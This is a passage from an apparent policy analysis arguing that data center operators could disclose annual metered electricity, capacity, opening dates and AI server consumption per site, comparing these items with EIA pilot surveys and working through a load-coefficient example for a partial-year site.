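The companies have a much stronger case for withholding monthly readings and detailed site plans than for withholding a single annual total. Meta already names its campuses and publishes their yearly electricity use, apparently without seeing this as a serious threat to its business or security. By the time the figures come out, they reveal little about when particular chips arrived. Concern about reputation may also explain some of the secrecy. According to Computing, a leaked memo indicated that Amazon would rather be criticized for secrecy than face the greater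 harm it expected from disclosing its water use.

Meta is a weaker precedent for colocation companies, however, because it mostly runs its own services and has few customers whose business its electricity figures could expose. It also doesn't itemize the sites it leases. A rule could account for these differences by requiring annual totals for company-owned campuses and allowing combined figures for rented buildings. The Harvard sample includes both kinds of site, so it would still lack disclosed figures for individual rented buildings.

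### The data that would replace the assumptions

The study could drop most of its assumptions if operators supplied four pieces of information for each site. EIA's pilots already asked for information similar to three of them.

| What the team assumed or left out | What would replace it | Closest item in EIA's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Sites draw 48–70% of their capacity | Annual metered electricity, including on-site generation | Annual electricity use and on-site generation |
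| Baxtel's figures all measure facility capacity | Capacity under one definition | None listed explicitly |
| Every site ran for the full year | Opening date, with dates of any expansions | Year of construction |
| No estimate of AI's share | Electricity used by AI hardware | Server metrics |

Meter readings matter most, because with one for every site the team could calculate the national total by adding them up, without using capacities or a load coefficient. Capacity would still be useful if only some operators shared readings, because the team could calculate a coefficient from the metered sites and apply it to the capacities of the rest.

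The opening date is needed to calculate that coefficient correctly for a new site. Suppose a 36 MW building opened on November 1, 2024, and used 80 GWh by the end of April 2025. Its coefficient would be 0.25 if calculated over the whole year, which would make the building look nearly empty, but 0.51 over the 181 days it was open. The year of construction isn't precise enough, because a building from 2024 could have run for all of the study period or only part of it.

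Measuring AI's share would take more work, because operators would have to agree on what to count. The simplest rule would have them report the electricity used by servers with AI chips, plus a proportional share of the cooling. This would separate AI from other work only roughly, but it would replace the guesses in current estimates about how many of the country's AI servers are in hyperscale buildings and how much power they draw there.
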